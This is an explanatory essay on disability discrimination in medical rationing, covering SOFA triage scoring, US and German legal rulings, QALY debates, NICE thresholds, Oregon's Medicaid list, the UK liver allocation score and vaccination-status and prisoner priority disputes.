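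The last column of the table concerns people who use a ventilator every day and bring it with them to the hospital. If a hospital could give the ventilator to somebody with a better chance of survival, the owner would risk death by seeking treatment for an infection. Reynolds, Guidry-Grimes and Savin (2020), in *Against Personal Ventilator Reallocation*, argue that a long-term user's ventilator is more like a part of the body than hospital equipment. They also report that around 2009, the World Health Organization favored including chronic-care patients in triage on the same terms as everyone else, while the US Veterans Health Administration thought that ethical arguments could support either position and chose to exempt these patients' ventilators.

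These agreements have limited legal weight. States revised their plans voluntarily, and the office closed the Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Utah complaints without finding anyone liable. The revised rules were also little tested in practice. Arizona authorized hospitals to use its crisis standards in June 2020, but the state's health director said none did, according to *Arizona revises crisis standards of care after federal complaint* in Becker's Hospital Review.

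In February 2022, HHS issued guidance that applied much the same terms to health providers that receive its funding. A hospital may give lower priority to a patient who will probably die before discharge even with aggressive treatment, provided it treats patients without disabilities the same way. It may consider an existing disability or diagnosis only if the condition is so severe that the treatment would not work, or that the patient would die before discharge or shortly afterwards.

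Many states did not follow the guidance. *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity* (Ennis, Riggan and colleagues, 2023) examined the 32 states that had written, publicly available triage procedures in June 2023. Twenty listed chronic or other conditions that could restrict a patient's access to care. Eleven of these states used the list to exclude patients, eight to lower their priority, and one to break ties. In five of the 11, the listed conditions would kill the patient almost immediately, which makes the exclusion much easier to defend.

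Twenty-one states considered how long patients would live after discharge. Most of those that specified a period used one of six months to two years, but New Jersey and Pennsylvania used five years. Pennsylvania had reached its agreement with the civil rights office three years earlier, and the announced changes did not include any to long-term survival.

The thresholds in the state plans seemed arbitrary. Oklahoma lowered the priority of patients with class II heart failure, a mild form in which ordinary activity causes some symptoms, whereas New Mexico did so only for class IV, which causes symptoms even at rest. One measure of dementia was "loss of ability to smile". A threshold for cystic fibrosis apparently came from survival data from the 1970s and 1980s, although treatment has improved greatly since then. Software would apply such thresholds as consistently as valid ones.

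### How SOFA can penalize a patient who doesn't speak

In *Valuing lives* (2011), the legal scholars Wolf and Hensel criticized exclusions for cognitive impairment and judgments about quality of life, anticipating much of the later dispute. But they considered SOFA consistent with disability law because it doesn't mention disability and measures how well organs work. SOFA's brain score, however, doesn't always measure how well the brain works.

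SOFA scores the brain with the Glasgow Coma Scale, on which a fully alert person gets 15 points: 4 for opening the eyes, 5 for speech and 6 for movement. A patient who makes no sound gets 1 point for speech. The coma total then determines the SOFA points, where more points mean worse organ failure:

| Coma scale total | SOFA points |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0 |
| 13–14 | 1 |
| 10–12 | 2 |
| 6–9 | 3 |
| 3–5 | 4 |

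Two hypothetical patients have equally severe pneumonia, each with 3 SOFA points for the lungs, 1 for the kidneys and 1 for blood clotting. Both are alert and follow instructions, but one has never been able to speak. The speaking patient has a coma score of 15 and a SOFA total of 5. The other has a coma score of 11 (4 for eye opening, 1 for speech and 6 for movement), which adds 2 SOFA points and makes the total 7.

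Under the hypothetical plan described earlier, the speaking patient gets 1 priority point and the other gets 2. If only one ventilator is left, the speaking patient receives it. Without the extra points, the two would have tied, and a lottery could have given each an equal chance. The whole difference is a direct effect of disability, because the inability to speak is unrelated to the pneumonia.

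The extra 2 points don't always change the ranking. A patient whose score rises from 3 to 5 stays in the best band. Of the 12 scores from 0 to 11, six (4, 5, 7, 8, 10 and 11) move into a worse band, so an auditor who tried only one patient could easily miss the problem.

A disability that also affects movement can raise the SOFA score further. If a patient with cerebral palsy is fully alert but cannot move on request, and only pulls away from pain, the movement score falls from 6 to 4. The coma total is then 9, which adds 3 SOFA points.

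The remedy is to score patients against their own baseline, meaning their usual condition before the new illness. Under HHS's 2022 guidance, for example, hospitals must adjust the coma scale for patients with cerebral palsy so that existing difficulties with speech or movement don't affect the score.

A hospital could make this adjustment by subtracting the patient's usual SOFA points from the current ones, or by giving full marks for speech because the patient's speech has not changed. The two methods can give different results. Suppose the patient who doesn't speak becomes slightly less responsive and the movement score drops from 6 to 5. The coma total falls from 11 to 10, but both totals earn 2 SOFA points, so subtraction gives 0 despite the decline. With full marks for speech, the coma total is 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, which earns 1 SOFA point, the same as for a speaking patient with the same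 decline. This second method is better, although it cannot detect new confusion that would normally show in speech. To detect that, clinicians need to use the patient's own means of communication, such as a letter board, or ask someone who knows the patient well.

Adjusting for other organs is harder. Ennis and colleagues report criticism that SOFA disadvantages people with chronic kidney disease, and Black patients in particular, because it counts long-standing kidney damage as if it were new. But unlike an inability to speak, kidney disease may make a patient more likely to die of the infection. Removing every kidney point could therefore overstate the patient's chance of survival, and keeping every point could understate it. The right adjustment depends on how much chronic kidney disease affects survival, which researchers can measure.

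JAMA published a revised score, SOFA-2, in October 2025. A coma score of 11 still adds 2 points, but clinicians can now use the movement response alone when they cannot assess the whole coma scale. A patient who can make a fist or give a thumbs-up on request then scores 0. This solves the problem for the patient in the example if the clinician records speech as impossible to assess rather than absent. It doesn't help someone with cerebral palsy who cannot move on request, so a plan that uses SOFA-2 still needs a baseline adjustment.

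Software cannot apply any of this without the patient's baseline. A coma score of 11 looks the same in a database whether the patient has never spoken or stopped speaking this morning. Felt and colleagues warn that during a surge, medical records may not be immediately available and hospitals may keep out the relatives or carers who could describe the patient's baseline.

### Survival after discharge and use of resources

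The civil rights office also objected to the plans' use of predicted long-term survival, but this objection is more disputed. Suppose two patients need the same ventilator, and each has a 70% chance of leaving the hospital alive with it and no chance without it. If they survived, one would live for about 20 more years and the other for about 2. A hospital that faced this choice 100 times would save about 70 people either way, but those people would live for a total of about 1,400 years if it always chose the first patient and about 140 if it always chose the second. Defenders of counting long-term survival think it would be wrong to ignore this difference.

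Their argument becomes harder to accept when maximizing years of life means saving fewer people. Suppose one patient has an 80% chance of surviving and would then live 5 more years, while another has a 60% chance and would live 15. The expected gains are 4 years and 9 years, so the second patient would be treated under a rule that maximizes years. Over 100 such choices, 20 fewer people on average would leave the hospital alive. In *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (2020), Emanuel, Persad and colleagues supported saving both lives and years of life, but argued that limited time and information during the pandemic justified treating length of life as the secondary aim.

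Critics doubt that triage officers can make these predictions. Ennis and colleagues point out that clinicians' forecasts are imprecise even within their own specialty, and that the uncertainty grows with the length of the forecast. They say it is difficult, if not clinically impossible, to follow Montana's and Oklahoma's instruction to consider ten-year survival for patients with cancer. HHS adds that survival long after discharge probably has little to do with whether ventilator treatment works, or with the need to ration during a temporary emergency.

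Critics also object that life expectancy reflects past disadvantage. Black, Hispanic and Native American people have more chronic disease than white people, partly because of worse living conditions and medical care. People with disabilities also have high rates of it. Years of untreated diabetes may shorten a patient's life expectancy and so lower their priority for a ventilator.

A more accurate AI model would weaken the first objection but not the second, because it might accurately predict that poor patients will die earlier. Limiting the prediction to survival of the current illness doesn't remove the effect of disadvantage either, since untreated diabetes can also make an infection more deadly. Caraccio and colleagues warn that rules that maximize the number of lives saved, without correcting for social disadvantage, may still lower the priority of the groups at greatest risk. But the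 narrower prediction keeps illnesses that would shorten life only years later from counting against a patient. It is the better choice for an emergency that will last weeks or months, even though it will sometimes save fewer years of life.

Counting patients' expected use of resources can save more lives. A ventilator that is free for 20 days could help one patient who needs it for 20 days or two patients who need it for 10 days each. If all three have the same chance of survival with it, treating the two patients would save twice as many people. A ban on this criterion can therefore lead to more deaths, which is a good reason to state exactly what the ban covers.

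HHS's guidance forbids hospitals from turning away a disabled patient with COVID-19 for needing more resources than others. It may also require them to allow extra time on a ventilator before deciding that treatment has failed, unless this would fundamentally alter the trial of treatment or impose an undue burden. Wolf and Hensel thought that a disabled patient could plausibly claim some extra time as a reasonable modification, but that the claim weakened as the extra time increased. Tennessee's revision makes a similar compromise by ruling out resource use as a criterion only where age or disability is the reason for it. Utah removed the criterion altogether, which is easier to apply but gives up more of its benefit.

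### The federal rule of 2024

In May 2024, HHS published a regulation under Section 504 that made many of these principles binding. The rule covers ordinary medical decisions as well as emergencies, and expressly includes decisions to allocate or withdraw treatment. Hospitals and other recipients of HHS money may not deny or limit treatment because of stereotypes about a disability, because they think the patient will be a burden on others, or because they believe a disabled person's life is worth less.

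Another provision covers patients who need treatment for a condition separate from their disability. A hospital may not refuse them a clinically appropriate treatment that it would offer to a similar patient without the disability. An auditor can test for this with a check similar to the comparison between two patients with the same outlook. If a patient has pneumonia and an intellectual disability, the auditor can remove the disability from the record, keep the pneumonia the same, and see whether the decision changes.

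The rule allows for medical judgment. A hospital may refuse treatment that it would not offer to anyone in that condition, or that current evidence shows is inappropriate for the particular patient, but it cannot present one of the prohibited beliefs as a medical reason. A separate provision restricts the use of measures such as QALYs.

Texas and other states challenged the rule in a lawsuit now called *Texas v. Kennedy*. The settlement proposed in August 2026 would not change the rule's provisions on medical treatment. Designers of ranking systems for US hospitals should therefore plan to comply with those provisions and treat the earlier agreements with states as examples of how the civil rights office has interpreted the law.

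### Germany's two court decisions

Nine people with disabilities or chronic illnesses complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the law did nothing to protect them if hospitals ran out of intensive care beds. The German constitution forbids disadvantaging anyone because of disability, and in December 2021 the court held that parliament had violated it by failing to act despite signs of a real risk.

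The German court did not object to ranking patients by their chance of surviving the current illness. It was concerned that doctors under pressure might assume that disabled patients had poor chances, or treat a disability as a sign of a short life. The US civil rights office drew a similar distinction, although it was interpreting federal statutes and the court was interpreting a constitution.

Parliament responded in 2022 by amending the Infection Protection Act. The amendment required hospitals to allocate scarce intensive care by patients' current, short-term chances of survival, and barred them from using disability, age, frailty or quality of life as criteria. Other illnesses could count only if they considerably reduced those short-term chances. The law also forbade doctors to withdraw treatment that was still appropriate and wanted in order to give the patient's place to someone else.

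Intensive care and emergency doctors challenged the law, arguing that it interfered with their professional freedom. In a September 2025 decision, published that November, the court struck down the triage provisions because the federal parliament had no power to enact them. The court therefore did not reject short-term survival as a criterion or withdraw the protection it had recognized in 2021. Its decision left triage rules to the German states, which could adopt different ones.

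### Disability and transplant lists

The ban on considering long-term survival cannot simply be applied to organs. HHS justified the ban on the grounds that emergencies are temporary, but the shortage of organs is permanent. A ventilator passes to another patient within days or weeks, whereas a donor kidney stays with its recipient for as long as it works, so its expected benefit depends partly on how long the recipient is likely to live with it.

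An intellectual disability is not by itself a reason to refuse a transplant. Suppose a woman with Down syndrome needs a kidney and could not manage anti-rejection drugs alone, but her sister gives her the pills every day. The relevant prediction is how often she will miss a dose with that help. A model trained on patients with intellectual disabilities who lacked support could badly underestimate her chances.

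State laws against transplant discrimination typically address this by requiring programs to take available support into account. They also usually let programs consider a disability if a doctor has evaluated the patient individually and found it medically significant for the transplant. Such laws do little for patients whose doctors never refer them, a problem also seen in alcohol-related liver disease. A fair test of these laws would therefore follow everyone with kidney failure and compare changes in referrals, listings and transplants between states with and without a law.

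## Counting life-years and quality of life

A triage rule can ignore fault and still rank some lives lower because of how it measures benefit, and the five checks do not test that measure. Most of the dispute about such measures concerns the quality-adjusted life year (QALY).

### How economists calculate QALYs

The term dates from the early 1970s, according to *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, and the measure spread in the 1990s as health systems began to assess whether new treatments were worth their cost. A year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. In the simplest case, the gain from a treatment is:

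QALYs gained = (years with treatment × weight with treatment) − (years without treatment × weight without treatment)

The weights come from surveys of the public. A widely used questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, describes health by five levels of severity in each of five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. That makes 3,125 possible health states. Researchers ask people to judge some of these states and use a statistical model to estimate weights for the rest. In one common method, the time trade-off, people imagine living for ten years in a given state and say how many years in full health would be equally good. If the answer is seven years, the weight is 0.7.

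Some health states get a weight below zero because respondents consider them worse than being dead. Schneider (2021) points out in *The QALY is ableist* that extending the life of a patient in such a state counts as a loss. With a weight of −0.2, five more years would count as minus one QALY, so a ranking rule would place that patient below someone the treatment could not help. Patients in these states usually consider their lives well worth living, but the weights reflect what the general public thinks.

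Suppose two patients will both die immediately without a treatment that would give either of them ten more years of life. One is otherwise in full health, and the other has a lasting disability with a weight of 0.5.

| Patient | Years added | Weight | QALYs gained | Equal value of life years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disability | 10 | 1.0 | 10 | 10 |
| Existing disability | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |

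The formula for a direct effect misses the disabled patient's lower ranking under QALYs if *b*, the expected benefit, is itself measured in QALYs. The direct effect of the disability is then zero, whereas it is −5 if *b* is measured in years of life. An auditor should therefore run the test with years of life as well as with the developers' own measure.

The last column of the table shows the equal value of life years gained, an alternative measure that the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a US nonprofit that assesses drug prices, uses alongside the QALY. It gives every added year the same weight, regardless of who lives it, so with a weight of 1, both patients gain 10. It therefore meets the standard in *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* that an increase in survival should be worth at least as much for sicker or more disabled patients as for others.

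But the alternative measure loses information when a treatment also improves quality of life. Suppose a new drug gives the disabled patient the same ten years and raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.8. The QALY gain rises from 5 to 8, but the equal-value gain stays at 10 and doesn't reflect the improvement. The institute's version counts improvements during years the patient would have lived anyway, but not during the added years. A plain count of life-years ignores quality of life entirely, so a hip replacement that ends years of pain without extending life scores zero.

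### Harris's objection and Singer's reply

Harris (1987), in *QALYfying the value of life*, made the best-known objection to ranking patients by quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which he called "double jeopardy". If a woman paralyzed in an accident later needs life-saving treatment, the low weight given to her quality of life counts against her. She may then die because of the misfortune she has already suffered.

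Harris also objected to counting life-years even without quality weights. In one of his examples, slightly simplified, a budget can give five people one more year each or give one man seven more years. Counting years favors the one man, and the other five die. Harris would save the five, because each person's life matters equally to that person and the aim should be to save as many lives as possible. For the same reason, he considered QALYs biased against older people, who usually have fewer years to gain.

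The economist Alan Williams, who helped develop the QALY, replied on the same pages that a given improvement in health should have equal value whoever receives it. Harris wanted equal weight for persons instead, so both men were defending a form of equality. Williams also thought Harris's view would forbid doctors to consider how much a patient could benefit from treatment.

Peter Singer, John McKie, Helga Kuhse and Jeff Richardson published a fuller reply in 1995. They pointed out that QALYs often favor disabled patients, because people in worse health have more room to improve. Pomona College's *QALY cases* (2015), a handout for a philosophy course, sets out their examples, in which every patient could live for another 40 years:

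| Patient | Treatment | QALYs without it | QALYs with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karen, paraplegic | Improves quality of life | 0.50 × 40 = 20 | 0.75 × 40 = 30 | 10 |
| Lisa, has a limp | Improves quality of life | 0.95 × 40 = 38 | 1.00 × 40 = 40 | 2 |
| Michelle, paraplegic | Heart transplant | 0 | 0.50 × 40 = 20 | 20 |
| Nina, has a limp | Heart transplant | 0 | 0.95 × 40 = 38 | 38 |

Karen comes before Lisa, but Nina gets the heart and Michelle dies. Singer and colleagues accepted this result and defended it with the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment, made famous by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose a rule without knowing who they will be. According to Pomona College's *QALYs and the original position*, Singer and colleagues argued that self-interested people behind the veil would want to save a life when survival is most in the interests of the person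 saved.

The course notes add a calculation that Singer and colleagues did not make, using two other patients who would also gain 20 and 38 QALYs from a heart. If the heart always goes to the patient who gains more, someone with an even chance of being either patient can expect to gain 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 38 = 19 QALYs. If a coin toss decides, the expected gain is 0.25 × 20 + 0.25 × 38 = 14.5 QALYs.

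Harris replied that everyone has an equal interest in continuing to live, so nobody behind the veil could regard one patient's survival as worth more than the other's. He distrusted the veil as a method because people behind it might choose something unjust, such as slavery. He also argued that under QALYs only half of the people would be eligible to survive, whereas a random choice makes everyone eligible. McKie, Kuhse and colleagues, in *Another peep behind the veil*, answered that a guaranteed 50% chance of surviving is still only a 50% chance. They are right about the arithmetic, because with one heart and two patients, one of them dies under either rule.

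The veil argument doesn't settle the main disagreement, because it takes the numbers 20 and 38 as given. If Michelle's interest in living is as strong as Nina's, the two numbers should be equal, and a person behind the veil would have no reason to prefer one rule to the other. Singer's side has to show that a lower quality of life makes survival less valuable to the person living it. That is plausible for someone in constant, untreatable pain, but much less so for Michelle, who might rate her own life as highly as Nina rates hers.

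Using disabled people's own ratings would reduce the problem, but the higher weights would also lower the measured benefit of treating a disability. If Michelle's weight rose from 0.5 to 0.95, she and Nina would tie for the heart. But Karen has the same condition as Michelle, so her weight without treatment would also rise to 0.95, and her treatment could then gain at most 2 QALYs instead of 10.

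*Bubbles under the wallpaper*, by Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord, is named for the way a system that removes one problem produces another somewhere else. For example, if every saved life counts the same, whatever its quality, then saving Michelle, who has paraplegia, is worth as much as saving Nina. But saving Michelle and also curing her paraplegia is worth no more than that, so the cure adds nothing.

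Harris can avoid that conclusion by letting quality of life decide which treatment Michelle gets, but not whether she or Nina gets treated. This seems the best approach for a triage rule. But a hospital that also ignored life expectancy, as Harris wanted, would have to toss a coin between a patient who would live for forty years and one who would live for a few months. He accepted that a few hours or days of life might not be worth having, but wanted the patient to decide. A rule-maker can accept his objection to quality weights and still count large differences in length of life.

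### Funding treatments and choosing between patients

The same QALY calculation can help a doctor choose a treatment for one patient, help a health service decide what to pay for, or rank patients who need the same organ. Harris did not object to the doctor's use. If most people would prefer a shorter, healthier life to a longer one in severe discomfort, that is a good reason to offer a patient the treatment that yields more QALYs. It doesn't follow that a stranger who would be healthier should live in that patient's place.

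Decisions about funding compare different groups of patients, so Harris objected to QALYs there too. He cited a BBC program's estimate that £200,000 would buy 10 QALYs through kidney dialysis, 266 through hip replacements or 1,197 through advice against smoking. A service that followed these figures strictly would let kidney patients die. But a health service with a fixed budget can't avoid such comparisons, since it will fund some treatments and not others even if it refuses to compare them openly.

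In England, NICE openly divides the extra cost of a new medicine by the extra QALYs it produces and compares the result with a threshold. In December 2025 the government announced that the standard range would rise from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY, and the new range took effect in spring 2026. NICE (2025) expected the change to allow three to five more recommendations a year. It already recommended about 70 a year, or 91% of the medicines it evaluated. The change applies only to technology appraisals, which mostly concern medicines. For treatments of ultra-rare diseases, NICE uses a range of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY.

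Suppose a medicine costs £60,000 more than current care and adds four years of life. If patients spend those years in full health, it costs £15,000 per QALY. If their condition gives those years a weight of 0.5, it costs £30,000 per QALY, and at 0.4 it costs £37,500, which is above the standard range. The weights can therefore make a life-extending medicine unavailable to a group of disabled patients. NICE's committees also hear from patients, carers and clinicians and consider other evidence before they decide.

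This is still very different from choosing between Michelle and Nina. NICE's recommendation covers everyone with the condition, so a patient who is also paraplegic gets the medicine on the same terms as anyone else. The manufacturer can also lower its price, which would not help when there is only one heart for two patients. For these reasons, *The Moral Justifications of Disability Discrimination in Health Care Allocation* treats discrimination through cost-effectiveness as more a philosophical problem than a practical one.

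Population averages also fit individuals poorly. Heale (2016), in *Individualised and Personalised QALYs in Exceptional Treatment Decisions*, considers these averages appropriate for NICE's policies but warns of problems when a patient is exceptional. A developer who copied NICE's weights into software for ranking patients would be using them for a purpose NICE's process does not serve.

The weights may soon change. NICE plans to introduce a new set of public valuations for the EQ-5D-5L after peer review and publication, and expects this may affect which medicines count as cost-effective. Any ranking system that used the weights would also change, even if patients' health stayed the same.

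### Oregon's list and the US limits on QALYs

Oregon's Medicaid plan was the first major legal test of quality-of-life ratings in the United States. The state wanted to extend Medicaid, the public insurance program for poor people, to more residents while ending coverage of treatments near the bottom of a ranked list. It based the ranking partly on a telephone survey in which residents rated quality of life in various states of health.

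The federal government rejected Oregon's plan on August 3, 1992, shortly after the main provisions of the Americans with Disabilities Act took effect. HHS (1992) concluded that the list rested substantially on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less. It cited research in which people without disabilities systematically undervalued the quality of life of people with disabilities. Oregon's commission had noticed that people who had experienced a health problem considered it less severe than others did.

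When Oregon replaced every value from the survey with 0.5, more than 120 services on the list moved by at least 30 places, and one moved by 161. The state nevertheless argued that the survey had only a limited effect. Anyone auditing a ranking system can run the same test by setting every quality weight to the same number and seeing which patients change rank.

HHS also objected to adjustments commissioners had made by hand for "quality of life" and "ability to function". It criticized the list for placing liver transplants for alcoholic cirrhosis at line 690, below the cutoff, and transplants for other cirrhosis at line 366, with no apparent medical reason for the difference. HHS did not forbid ranking treatments, and it allowed Oregon to consider neutral factors such as cost.

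The next administration approved the plan in March 1993 but still had concerns about disability law and asked for further changes, according to NASHP's *Breakthrough or Barrier?*. In 2022, Oregon confirmed to a federal advisory body that it was still using QALYs, as the National Council on Disability's *NCD Letter to Center for Medicaid and CHIP Services* (2022) reports. The council also learned that federal officials were not checking state Medicaid plans for QALYs.

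Congress had by then restricted QALYs in Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people and some people with disabilities. The law, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Limitations on Certain Uses of Comparative Clinical Effectiveness Research*, forbids the health secretary to use a QALY, or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, as a threshold for coverage or payment. Officials also may not use federally funded research comparing how well treatments work in a way that treats extending an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person's life as less valuable. They may still use evidence that one treatment extends such a person's life more than another does.

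The 2024 Section 504 rule makes a similar distinction. Hospitals, state programs and others that receive HHS money may not deny someone a service, or provide it on worse terms, by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. The rule does not ban QALYs by name, and researchers may still use them in academic work. HHS refused requests to extend this restriction to gains in quality of life, because counting those gains often helps disabled people. In the examples from Singer and colleagues, the restriction would prevent a hospital from using the weights to give Nina the heart, but a program could still count how much Karen's treatment improves her life.

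Developers can't avoid the restriction by including the discount in a larger score. HHS explained that a composite measure may break the rule if one component discounts life extension and affects the decision, even if another component favors disabled patients. The provision on individual medical treatment would probably also prohibit a hospital from denying a patient care by discounting their quality of life.

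Some members of Congress want to go further. In February 2024 the House voted 211 to 208 for a bill to stop all federal health programs from using prices based on QALYs, as Ripon Advance's *House advances GOP-led Protecting Care for All Patients Act* reports. The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee and did not become law. A successor, introduced in June 2025, would also cover state programs with federal funding. Congress Docket's *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025) lists the successor's last action as its referral to House committees on the day it was introduced.

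The 2024 bill also banned "similar measures", and *House Passes QALY Ban Bill* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2024) describes experts' worry that this phrase could stifle all comparisons of how well treatments work. The concern is reasonable, because although a ban on discounting added years would protect Michelle, extending it to measures of quality of life could make it harder to show that Karen's treatment is worth paying for.

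### The time horizon in the UK's liver score

A measure can give every year of life equal weight and still favor some patients through its time horizon, the period over which it counts benefit. The Transplant Benefit Score, which the UK has used since 2018 to offer many donor livers, is a good example. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) defines the benefit as:

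transplant benefit = expected survival with this particular liver − expected survival without a transplant

One statistical model estimates how long the patient would survive on the waiting list, and another estimates survival after the transplant, taking the donor into account. Both count survival only over the next five years, so the largest possible benefit is five years. The score mainly ranks adults waiting for a liver from a donor declared dead by brain-stem criteria. Super-urgent patients come first, and transplant centers choose the recipient when the donor was declared dead after their heart stopped.

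Two hypothetical patients show what the five-year limit does. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that doctors know exactly how long each would live.

| Patient | Survival without transplant | Survival with transplant | Lifetime gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year-old | 3 years | 30 years | 27 years | 5 − 3 = 2 years |
| 65-year-old | 1 year | 12 years | 11 years | 5 − 1 = 4 years |

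The 65-year-old gets the liver, although the 30-year-old would gain more than twice as many years. The 30-year-old would come first only if the horizon were longer than 14 years. Even if the 30-year-old would also die within a year without a transplant, the two would tie at four years each.

Critics object that this puts younger patients at a disadvantage. Most recipients live at least five years after a transplant, so survival with the new liver varies little between patients, and the score depends mostly on how soon they would die without one. Younger patients tend to survive longer on the waiting list, and the score ignores the decades they might live after a transplant. Allocation did shift from younger to older patients after the scheme began.

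The transplant service defends the score by its results for the whole waiting list. A working group set up in 2013 compared several systems by how well they reduced deaths on the list and extended survival from the day a patient joined it. The group recommended offering livers by transplant benefit. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* likewise predicts more years of life from the available livers and fewer deaths among people waiting. After the change, short-term deaths on the list fell and death rates became similar across age groups, which suggests that the previous system had left older patients at greater risk.

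These results strongly support giving the liver to the 65-year-old, who would otherwise die first. The 30-year-old may get a later one but may become much sicker in the meantime, and equal death rates don't measure the harm of waiting. A lifetime horizon would have the opposite fault, because it would nearly always favor the young, as Harris complained about QALYs. It would also depend on forecasts several decades ahead. No horizon is neutral, so a rule-maker should calculate the ranking with several and explain the choice.

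The score also ignores quality of life, which some patients want it to count. Primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC) is a bile duct disease that often affects fairly young adults and can cause severe itching, exhaustion and repeated infections. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a patient charity's response to a review of the scheme, complains of longer waits and a score that does not adequately reflect the disease's burden. If a transplant raised a PSC patient's quality weight from 0.5 to 0.8 during three years they would have lived anyway, the patient would gain 0.9 QALYs, but the Transplant Benefit Score would count this as zero. Quality weights would help this patient, as they help Karen, but applying them to the added years as well would bring back the penalty for Michelle. A score could count the improvement and still give all added years equal weight.

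The service updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022. In 2025 it formally reviewed whether to keep the scheme or change it, as British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) explains. Patient charities asked the service to have the calculation peer-reviewed and present it more clearly. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) calls the calculation "complex and somewhat abstract" and says that the weight of each variable is unclear.

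The service presented draft recommendations in September 2025, and PSC Support endorsed those that addressed the disadvantage to PSC patients. Later that year, NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) described ongoing work to evaluate and implement any changes the review required. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 kept transplant benefit as the basis for these offers. Its listed changes covered only how many livers a center may accept at once and when surgeons may split a liver between two patients.

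## Priority for vaccination, service, donation or a clean record

QALYs and the Transplant Benefit Score are meant to measure what a treatment does for the patient. Other rules raise patients' priority as a reward, or lower it as a penalty, for conduct that has little to do with their own prognosis, such as refusing a vaccine, committing a crime, nursing the sick or signing an organ donor card.

### Vaccination status in intensive care

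In August 2021, hospitals around Dallas were filling with COVID-19 patients, most of them unvaccinated. Robert Fine, co-chair of the task force that writes the region's triage guidelines, emailed members a memo on allocating intensive care if beds ran out. Its central argument, quoted in The Independent, was that vaccination "decreases severe infection and death", so doctors could consider it when judging a patient's likelihood of survival. After the memo leaked, the task force's chair said that doctors would not use vaccination status and, according to D Magazine, described the memo as material for internal discussion.

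FOX 4's *Vaccination status being considered for admittance at overwhelmed North Texas hospitals* reports that the memo acknowledged many people were "angry and frustrated with the unvaccinated" but rejected blame and said triage should depend on survival.

The claim about survival doesn't follow from the evidence in the memo. Vaccination makes people less likely to become critically ill, but patients competing for an intensive care bed are already critically ill. Doctors would need to know whether vaccinated patients survive more often once they are critically ill. The Hastings Center's *Should Covid Vaccination Status Be Used to Make Triage Decisions?*, an essay by five specialists in ethics, public health and intensive care, pointed out that nobody had adequate data on this at the time.

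Later studies disagree. Grapsa, Adamos and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between Vaccination Status and Mortality Among Intubated Patients*, followed 265 patients on ventilators in three Greek hospitals. Of the 26 who were fully vaccinated, 61.5% died in intensive care, compared with 68.2% of the others. The vaccinated patients were older and had more chronic illness, and after adjustment for this their risk of death was 45% lower (plausible range 6% to 68%). But *A Comparison of the Outcomes of COVID-19 Vaccinated and Nonvaccinated Patients* found similar mortality in both groups among 133 intensive care patients. Stella, Berardi and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical features and 28-day mortality predictors of vaccinated patients*, describe the data as conflicting.

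Even the Greek result would be hard to turn into a rule. Grapsa and colleagues counted patients as fully vaccinated only if they had finished the initial course between two weeks and five months before going on a ventilator. A record that only lists a patient as "vaccinated" lacks that information. A rule that deducted points for being unvaccinated but ignored age and chronic illness could also favor the patient with the worse outlook.

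The memo's exceptions suggest that the rule was partly based on blame. Doctors were to make allowances for patients who were unvaccinated for reasons beyond their control, such as a medical contraindication, a recent infection, or a caretaker's refusal. A recent infection may be a medical reason for an exception, because it gives some immunity. But a patient who is allergic to the vaccine is as unprotected as one who refused it, so a rule based on chances of survival would treat them alike. The Hastings Center essay notes that the task force made no such allowances for heart, kidney or lung disease. It also warns that the rule would have fallen more heavily on Black Texans, who made up 12% of the population and 15% of COVID-19 cases but had received only 9% of the vaccine doses.

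Some writers defend openly counting vaccination as a matter of responsibility. *Rationing, Responsibility, and Vaccination during COVID-19* describes the legal scholar Christopher Robertson's argument that vaccination is a better criterion for responsibility than drinking or smoking. It is a yes-or-no fact, often in the medical record, and an unvaccinated patient who arrives with COVID-19 directly threatens to take a bed from somebody else. The paper tests this argument on two invented patients who both end up needing a ventilator. Megan is unvaccinated, but lives alone and never leaves home or meets anyone. Pauline is vaccinated but ignores all other public health advice. Robertson's rule favors Pauline, although Megan may have done more to avoid needing a ventilator. Booster doses also weaken the claim that vaccination is a simple yes-or-no fact, because they make it a matter of degree.

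### Prisoners in Colorado's vaccine plan

Colorado's first vaccine plan, from October 2020, gave early priority to people in shared housing, including prisoners. Quandt (2020), in *Incarcerated people and corrections staff should be prioritized in COVID-19 vaccination plans*, put the COVID-19 case rate in prisons at four times the rate outside. After a guest editorial in The Denver Post attacked the plan, Governor Jared Polis told reporters there was "no way" that prisoners would get the vaccine before "people who haven't committed any crime", as The Colorado Sun (2020) reported. A week later the state published a new plan that gave prisoners no specific place in the vaccination order. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that the state had not consulted its advisory panel on the change, and that people in homeless shelters lost their priority too.

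Polis's office said that being a prisoner would not affect when someone got the vaccine. The governor later said that a 67-year-old in prison would have access at the same time as other 67-year-olds, according to CBS News. Treating prisoners like everyone else their age ignores the higher risk of infection in prison. Suppose that over three months 2 in 100 unvaccinated people would catch the virus outside prison and 8 in 100 inside, and that the vaccine prevents 90% of infections. Vaccinating a thousand people would then prevent 18 infections outside or 72 inside. The Journal's *Colorado vaccinates prison workers as inmate cases rise* reports that a coalition including the state's Black Democratic legislators told Polis that the new plan did not fulfill his own principle of "saving the most lives". Prison staff, who worked in the same buildings, kept their early priority.

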